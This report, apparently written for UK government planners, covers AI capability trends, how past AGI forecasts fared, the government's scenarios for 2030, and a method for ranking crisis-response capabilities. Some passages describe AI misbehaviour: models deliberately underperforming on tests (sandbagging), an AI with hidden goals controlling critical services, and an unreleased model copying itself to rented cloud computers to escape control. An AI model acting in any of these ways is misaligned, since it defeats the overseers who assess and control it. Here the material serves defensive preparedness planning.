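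Planners should not use METR's result to halve the ministers' four-month doubling time to two months, which would turn an eightfold rise over a year into a 64-fold one. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had already fallen from eight months to under five, and METR may have measured some of the same acceleration, so halving the ministers' figure could count it twice.

Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if it is right, AI progress may not have sped up as much, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

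They would wait less if they chose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The person or model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. This separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt.

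Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty was large (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

At that rate, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the rise could be anywhere from about 5-fold to about 130-fold, which is too wide a range to plan with. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of the final results. Final scores had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, a rise of about 1.8-fold a year. AI models were getting much quicker at matching an expert's result, but their lead over the expert's best result was growing far more slowly.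 The problems also had quick feedback and easily checked answers, and a lot of real research lacks both.

### When anyone can download it

Defenders also need to know when a capability will reach people who want to misuse it. At first, only the developer's customers can use a new closed model, and the developer can monitor them, block them or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

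AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the longer cyber ranges. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

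That is close to an earlier estimate in AISI's *Trends Report*, which covered more than cyber security and cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models trail it by four to seven months, one should be able to solve Zero Energy between mid-March and mid-June 2027, which gives defenders a rough deadline. It could happen sooner, because GPT-6 Astra came out earlier and could already solve the range. The reacting hospital, which began to speed up its patching on 1 December, would not finish until September. Those nine months are longer than the lag, so a hospital that waits for a closed model to succeed before it starts would finish too late.

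This deadline is approximate. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Attackers may also get the capability early by stealing a closed model or bypassing its safeguards. Any later warning could be very short. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within eleven days, by 27 July. The British and American institutes jointly tested its cyber abilities for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

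### Where trend data fail

Capability can depart sharply from a measured trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. On AISI's February curve, a model released seven months later should have managed about 45 minutes. Mythos completed all six of AISI's tasks estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, but doubling the starting point raises the projection to only an hour and a half. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and said its curve was neither a prediction nor a law. Progress could also slow down, and the curve would not show that in advance either.

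Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI limits each attempt at its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further through its cyber ranges as the token budget grew, with no sign of levelling off. A well-funded attacker may therefore get more out of a model than its time horizon suggests.

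Public trends also leave out models that companies have not released. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber danger. A model can reach that level by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A hospital can mostly plan around release dates, because criminals usually have to wait for them, but a government worried about model theft or AI research itself needs to know what companies have before release.

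A model might also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI found that some models could do this when told to, and that its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a harder task. By late 2025, AISI had not detected any model sandbagging unprompted. Still, a low score is less reliable than a high score as evidence of what a model can do.

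The most immediate problem is a shortage of tests difficult enough for current models. The longest task in AISI's narrow set would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has the same difficulty with the skills used in AI research.

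A test that is too easy can hide a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on Irregular's simulated network attacks rose only from 94% to 100%, but on Zero Energy the older model failed every time and the newer one solved every completed run. The models were almost equally good at avoiding detection (51% and 52%), a skill that matters more against active defenders, which Zero Energy did not have. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets. A planner could use the results on detection and hardened targets to judge which defences may last longest, but a trend line for 2027 will need harder tests, which take months to build.

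## Expert forecasts and their record

A trend line shows how fast AI models have improved, but planners still have to judge whether that rate will continue. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters concluded that progress was speeding up and moved their predicted dates earlier by a year or more. Some had made earlier predictions, and enough of those can now be checked to give an idea of how far a government should trust the new ones.

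### What forecasters expect by the end of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published the most detailed new estimate on 10 November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is reached when a company would rather have a research team made up only of AI systems than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

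In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, still gave only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues used that estimate to calculate that AI itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their computer model had put the chance of that speedup by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

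The group made the new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. In the runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors.

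*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a team of forecasters who look for early signs of global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Two founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive, but they define it differently. In October, Demis Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could arrive by 2028 or perhaps 2029 (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). He means an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. His proposed test is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out Einstein's general theory of relativity (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, the news site Digg reported. Legg means an AI that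 can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, which is a much easier standard to meet than Hassabis's.

A larger panel expects a much longer wait. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the tasks better than a strong professional (one who outperforms 90% of colleagues), at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The survey closed six months before METR's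 report came out.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would prefer AI researchers to the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Shane Legg | AI does what an ordinary person's mind can do | Over 50% (provisionally 65%) before 2028 |
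| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in every desk job, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Averaging these figures would mislead officials because they refer to different milestones. An AI could meet Legg's criterion and fail Hassabis's test. It could also replace AI researchers but perform poorly as a lawyer, or outperform every lawyer but cost more than any law firm would pay.

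Forecasts of harm depend on what the AI does and how people respond, as well as on how capable it is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, distinguishes the time until AI has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI acting against human wishes would stop people from living normally.

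Few published forecasts concern exactly the same event, but Mowshowitz also forecast the superhuman researcher and put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%.

### How year-ahead forecasts turned out

The AI 2025 survey is the best test of forecasts made about a year ahead. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the website AI Digest asked 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Many respondents were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

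| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| Very hard maths (FrontierMath) | 2–24% | 40% | 41% | About right |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | Too slow |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
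| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | Much too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The maths forecast is less impressive than it seems. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best maths score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered after the announcement had already seen more than half of the year's rise.

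The hacking forecast was the least accurate of the five about AI ability. The median respondent expected scores to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47. Some respondents thought the tests were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, but the companies published them.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cyber security, 65% for models acting on their own, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. One event cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong, but many respondents had reasoned that models would not give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to give such help. Forecasters therefore did worst on cyber attack and biological weapons, underestimating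 AI in both, and these areas matter more to a government than maths scores do.

Respondents' revenue forecasts were too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have meant at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern, partly because some expected job losses that hadn't happened.

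The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a more recent test of expert forecasts. In April 2026, the best AI model could do software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The panel's median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. At the four-month doubling time in the ministers' letter, going from three hours to eight would take less than six months.

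In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including Todd's own as a panel member, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath but predicted a score of only 32% for the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% a year early, and 94% by September.

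Todd blames two mistakes. The first was assuming that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow part of the way back to its older rate. The second was thinking about gains in test scores as percentage points rather than ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of questions a model can answer, so a model at 10% on the same trend may next reach 20% rather than 12%.

Todd's tally probably makes forecasters look somewhat more cautious than they were, because October 2026 was too early to show that a year-end forecast had predicted too much progress, though not to show that it had predicted too little. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may turn out too high. The 2026 forecasts can't be scored fairly until January.

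The biggest error was in a much longer-range forecast. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

People who do well at one-year questions may not do well at longer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an account of its tournament on threats to human survival, describes the link between short-range and long-range accuracy as an open question. The institute hopes to answer it as the 2030 forecasts come due.

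### AI 2027 as a forecast

The best-known AI forecast, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because they thought a long delay was much more plausible than an arrival in 2025. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 by the time the scenario came out, though readers often took the title as the date the group expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the writers, suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would go more slowly about four times out of five.

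The scenario made enough numerical predictions to be checked. An outside reader judged in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) that reality was about one month behind the scenario in September 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finding that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they later revised to about 75%. Scores for fixing software had barely moved by mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

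AI's boost to AI research scored below the average, at only 17% of the predicted amount in that grading, according to Second Thoughts, a newsletter that has criticised the scenario. The scenario depends on this boost, so a sceptic in February 2026 had good reason to discount the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Their measure had gone from the worst result to one of the best, although the later figure comes from one company and is very uncertain.

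Forecasters have moved their predicted dates both later and earlier. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that the very fast progress that had seemed possible for that year, such as models handling eight-hour tasks half the time, had not appeared. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had also moved later, to a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if doing so meant laying off all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median earlier, to mid-2028.

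In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted that nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to handle. The jump came in November. The dates don't form a single series because the milestones differ, but a forecast that can move by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a fixed twelve-month plan.

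Members of the group have good but imperfect forecasting records. In the AI 2025 survey, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did especially well on hacking. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, where both overestimated progress. Of the survey's questions, the one on RE-Bench is closest to what the group is forecasting now.

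### The case for slower change

Some sceptics accept that models are improving quickly but doubt that this will have large effects soon. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades and puts less weight on test scores. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

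Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cited a study in which AI agents wrote more code but companies did not finish more software, because people could not review the code fast enough. It also cited a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Todd found no large effects on employment or GDP, as most forecasters had expected.

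Total AI revenue has beaten nearly every forecast, but $100 billion a year is less than half of one per cent of the American economy. Revenue can therefore reach that level long before AI changes how a country works.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect jobs to change gradually. It is much less reassuring about cyber attacks, because criminal gangs do not need to retrain staff or satisfy a reviewer, and the first few to adopt a tool can do most of the harm. Institutions such as hospitals have to reorganise before they can patch faster, so the gap between them and attackers grows if attackers adopt AI more quickly.

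Other sceptics doubt that faster AI research will compound, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. Research needs computing power and time for experiments as well as ideas, and the easiest ideas may run out first. In 2025 researchers disagreed so much about this that METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow if AI reached various scores on tests of AI research.

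METR's 2026 report makes it hard to argue that AI barely speeds up AI research. It does not show whether the gains compound, because a company can double its speed once and then stay at that speed. Lifland and colleagues also considered whether AI's contribution had grown from a factor of 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. If both numbers are right, the effect was growing quickly, but two uncertain estimates are not enough to establish a trend. A compounding effect should also appear in other companies' models, and METR's estimate was lower when it included them.

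Sceptics' forecasts have held up less well in mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress there in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, in November 2026. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. A computer can also check a proof, but not a hospital's business plan. The results are strong evidence that AI can find new ideas, but weaker evidence about how it handles messy work with slow feedback.

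One of Patel's main doubts was that models do not learn on the job as people do. Patel has since changed position, and by November expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

### Who gains from a short date or a long one

AI companies can attract investors and staff by predicting that their products will soon transform the world. The technology critic Paris Marx has called predictions of an AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. Wennerberg, who reports Marx's view, thinks safety researchers are sincere. A company facing new regulation has the opposite incentive and may prefer to tell legislators that dangerous models are years away.

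The public record of bold predictions is poor. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, of which one had come true (that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad). Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its sample isn't random. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen. In a twelve-month plan, a delay of that length could move a capability from this year's budget to next year's.

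Some company forecasts are also hard to check until it is too late to act on the result. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but said it would probably prove wrong and called for intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner.

Campaigners benefit from early forecast dates because an emergency is a better reason to act than a distant risk. The day after the November update, Häggström (2026) called for the "emergency brakes" in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. The forecasters campaign as well. Lifland and colleagues used the update to call for a pause. The AI Futures Project (2026) had already published proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Their forecast also assumes no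 deliberate slowdown, so nobody will be able to test it if governments follow their advice. However, in 2025 Kokotajlo moved the dates later, which is some evidence of honesty because it did not help the campaign.

Governments have mixed incentives too. Forecasting an early date for rapid AI gains helps a security ministry or a testing institute ask for money and powers, while a later date lets ministers leave the cost to their successors and avoid alarming investors. Politicians are safest giving no date or probability, as Kendall and Jarvis did in April, because nobody can then prove the forecast wrong.

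Officials who know a forecaster's incentives still can't tell which way to correct the forecast. The respondents who expected companies to hide their hacking scores had thought carefully about the companies' incentives, and this reasoning made their forecasts worse. Officials do better to check whether the forecaster named an event and a date, and how the forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out.

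### From a spread of forecasts to a planning assumption

A *planning assumption* is a statement about the future that every department agrees to use. Forecasts of AGI rarely make good planning assumptions, because a hospital cannot tell from them what it would have to do differently. A forecast from Sentinel is closer to what a government needs. In April 2026, its forecasters gave a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyber attack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage by 20 April 2027 (Sempere, 2026). They cited three email worms of the early 2000s as attacks that had caused that much damage. A finance ministry could use the 14% figure with little change, although it covers the whole world and predates models released later that year.

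Officials usually have to estimate the probability themselves. Suppose that in December 2026 a science ministry wants to know whether to plan for automated AI research. It could use only forecasts of whether the superhuman researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. That leaves Lifland and colleagues, who call it likely (say 60%), and Mowshowitz, who puts it a little under 50% (say 40%). Both were reacting to the same METR report, so their forecasts are not fully independent. The ministry should also include a sceptic. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did not forecast this event, but people who expect AGI in 2050 would presumably give it a low chance, perhaps 5%.

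The average of 60, 40 and 5 is 35%. The ministry could correct this for past errors, but they point in different directions. Forecasters in general expected too little from AI, while two of the AI Futures forecasters expected too much on the most relevant test. It therefore rounds the figure to one in three and writes:

> We assume a one in three chance that, by 31 December 2027, a leading AI company could replace its human researchers with AI. Informed estimates range from about 5% to 60%. Each department should know what it would do if this happens, and its plans should still work if it doesn't. We will review this figure every three months, and immediately if outside assessors find that a second company has doubled its pace.

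The numbers are rough, and another official might choose 20% or 45%. Under the threshold rule, that choice only affects measures with thresholds between those two figures, so officials can focus on those measures. The instruction to make plans that work either way follows Mowshowitz, who warns equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

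The ministry can estimate how dangerous rapid AI progress would be separately from how likely it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. An official who thinks rapid progress has a one in three chance would combine these into about 0.4%. If a new report leads the official to raise that chance to two in three, the combined figure rises to about 0.7%, and the ministry doesn't have to revisit its estimate of how dangerous rapid progress would be.

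The ministry should publish a few smaller forecasts that come due by the summer, such as the longest task a model will complete in METR's tests by June 2027, or the date when a downloadable model first solves AISI's Zero Energy network. If models reach those milestones in February, officials will know that they have probably underestimated the pace of progress, with ten months left to change the plan.

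## Scenario studies and government exercises

If a ministry assumes a one in three chance of automated AI research, its departments know how seriously to take the risk but not what to do about it. To plan a response, officials need a hypothetical scenario that specifies who has the new AI, what has gone wrong, and how long ministers have to decide.

Officials can work through a scenario together even when they disagree about how likely it is. One might put the chance of a rogue AI model next year at 1% and another at 30%, but after reviewing the relevant laws, both may agree that nobody in government has the power to switch the model off. They will still have to consider the likelihood when they decide how much to spend on fixing this.

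### Five worlds for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with help from AISI and the science department, sets out a common set of scenarios that the British government hopes all departments will use. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six axes.

| World | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
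| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high access score means many companies compete and open-weight models nearly match closed ones. A high security score means AI mostly does what its users intend and criminals do limited harm with it.

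In Slow Burn, AI progress slows, organisations give AI little freedom to act alone, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. Progress is equally slow in Open Frontier, but powerful models are available to everyone, and states and criminals use them to run cyber campaigns lasting weeks. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. AI is just as capable in Transformation Economy, but companies use it to replace staff, unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and the leading system has hidden goals and controls critical services.

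For the first edition, in 2023, analysts defined two extreme outcomes for each of five axes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The government did not publish that edition until April 2025. The 2026 edition rewrites every scenario and makes job losses a separate axis.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario. For example, the health department might plan to protect hospitals by buying an American AI system that repairs their software. The plan works in Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier, hospitals can choose from many cheap tools, but attackers generally stay ahead. In Transformation Economy, access to the best systems can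 depend on a country's relations with Washington. In Take-Off, the AI making the repairs may be working against its owners. The department would learn that it needs a second supplier and some way of repairing systems without AI.

The five worlds are less useful for a twelve-month plan. Progress in both slow worlds slows only after 2028, so a department can't use any of the five to test what happens if AI stalls in 2027. Take-Off, the most extreme world, may also come too late. In it, AI passes human experts from 2029, whereas Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of this before 2028. The bottom of the capability axis already looks too low. It describes AI in 2030 that supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, but OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem three months after the scenarios came out.

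### What a government must be able to do

After a stress test, a department has a list of problems. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI scenarios stay underused because nobody turns them into a list of response capabilities, meaning things a government must be able to do in a crisis. One of their examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented computers in the cloud. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need. Worked out in full, the answers might look like this:

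1. Learn that it has happened. The developer or the cloud company has to notice, and has to know whom in government to call.
2. Put one agency in charge within hours.
3. Reach the developer's engineers, the cloud companies and allied governments.
4. Trace the copies, which requires access to the cloud companies' records of who is renting what.
5. Order the companies to shut the copies down, and get other governments to do the same abroad.
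6. Keep hospitals and other customers running if they share the same data centres.
7. Check that no copy has survived.

The last two go beyond the original questions, but a minister would soon ask about them. None of the seven depends on how likely the escape is. Most also require work that takes far longer than the crisis would allow, such as writing a law or building up a list of trusted contacts.

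Preparing for every scenario would require more capabilities than a government could afford. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose a way to rank the capabilities. They start with four threats and choose three axes for each threat, each with two possible values.

| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have the AI | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun recursive self-improvement |
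| Concentration of power | Somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | The user has authority to use the AI this way or lacks it | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| Biological harm | Somebody intends it or nobody does | The user has authority or lacks it | Few or many have the AI |
| Cyber attack | Somebody intends it or nobody does | Few or many have the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

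Three axes with two options each give eight combinations for each threat. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination, and chose the most severe one where several fitted. They ended up with just under 30 scenarios, selected for variety rather than likelihood.

They describe each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off a model that people are already using. There are 65 of these pairs. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

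- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

The rater then scores effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects range from only financial and operational costs to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

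To illustrate with invented ratings, a rater might judge an order to shut down rented computers applicable and necessary for the escaped model, but not deployable in a country without the legal power to issue it. The order might score 3 for effectiveness if issued early, and 2 for side effects because innocent customers would lose service. Timing changes the scores, so raters assess each action at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

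Finally, the government picks a decision rule and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability passes it.

| Decision rule | A capability passes if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
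| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than usual, because the rule does not ask whether the benefit outweighs the cost.

### Results of the pilot

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and only one or two members of the research team rated each one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every ranking rule, so ministers could agree on where to start before they agreed on how much risk to accept.

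The ranking changed under the decisive-only rule, which is the strictest about effectiveness. Mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios (roughly one), while cutting off a deployed model ranked first with 32% (roughly nine). This is probably because a meeting of agencies helps in almost any crisis but does not stop a model. A government that funded capabilities in the no-regret order could end up with excellent coordination but no way to cut off a deployed model.

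Responses to loss-of-control scenarios were the most fragile. In some of these scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities to be indispensable, so the whole response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing. If each capability had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, a response that needed three of them would succeed 73% of the time, but one that needed 12 would succeed only 28% of the time.

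That conclusion depends partly on the yes-or-no gate, which treats a capability as either indispensable or not. A government that traced most copies of an escaped model would probably still be better off than one that traced none. But the raters also found loss of control the hardest threat to improvise against. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what an unprepared government could do was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological harm (38%) and cyber attack (36%) because existing agencies could do part of the work.

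Nine of the 13 capabilities were already useful in scenarios of global catastrophe. Preparing for the existential scenarios added only four more, for containing computing power, models, deployed services and infrastructure.

The other 52 capabilities could change any of these results. A complete table would have about 1,800 combinations of capability and scenario, each needing up to five judgements from more than one expert. Many would be guesses, since no state has ever tried to contain an escaped AI model. The method also does not show when a government should start building a capability or how much it should spend. Its main advantage over an ordinary expert report is that critics can dispute a specific rating and check whether changing it alters the order.

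### Britain's official list of risks

Britain uses the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified assessment of risks that could cause a national emergency, to decide which emergencies to plan for. The government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the rules for including a risk exclude the kind of uncertain, novel risk that advanced AI poses.

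A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) sets out those rules. There must be a credible possibility of the risk occurring within two years. This generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, although the rules also allow "credible evidence" instead.

A one-year AI scenario should easily pass both tests. It falls well within the two-year limit, and published forecasts are far above the minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000. Sentinel's 14% forecast for a very costly cyber attack is 14,000 times that minimum, though the forecast covers the whole world. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress is only 0.08%, but that is still more than 10 in 100,000 a year.

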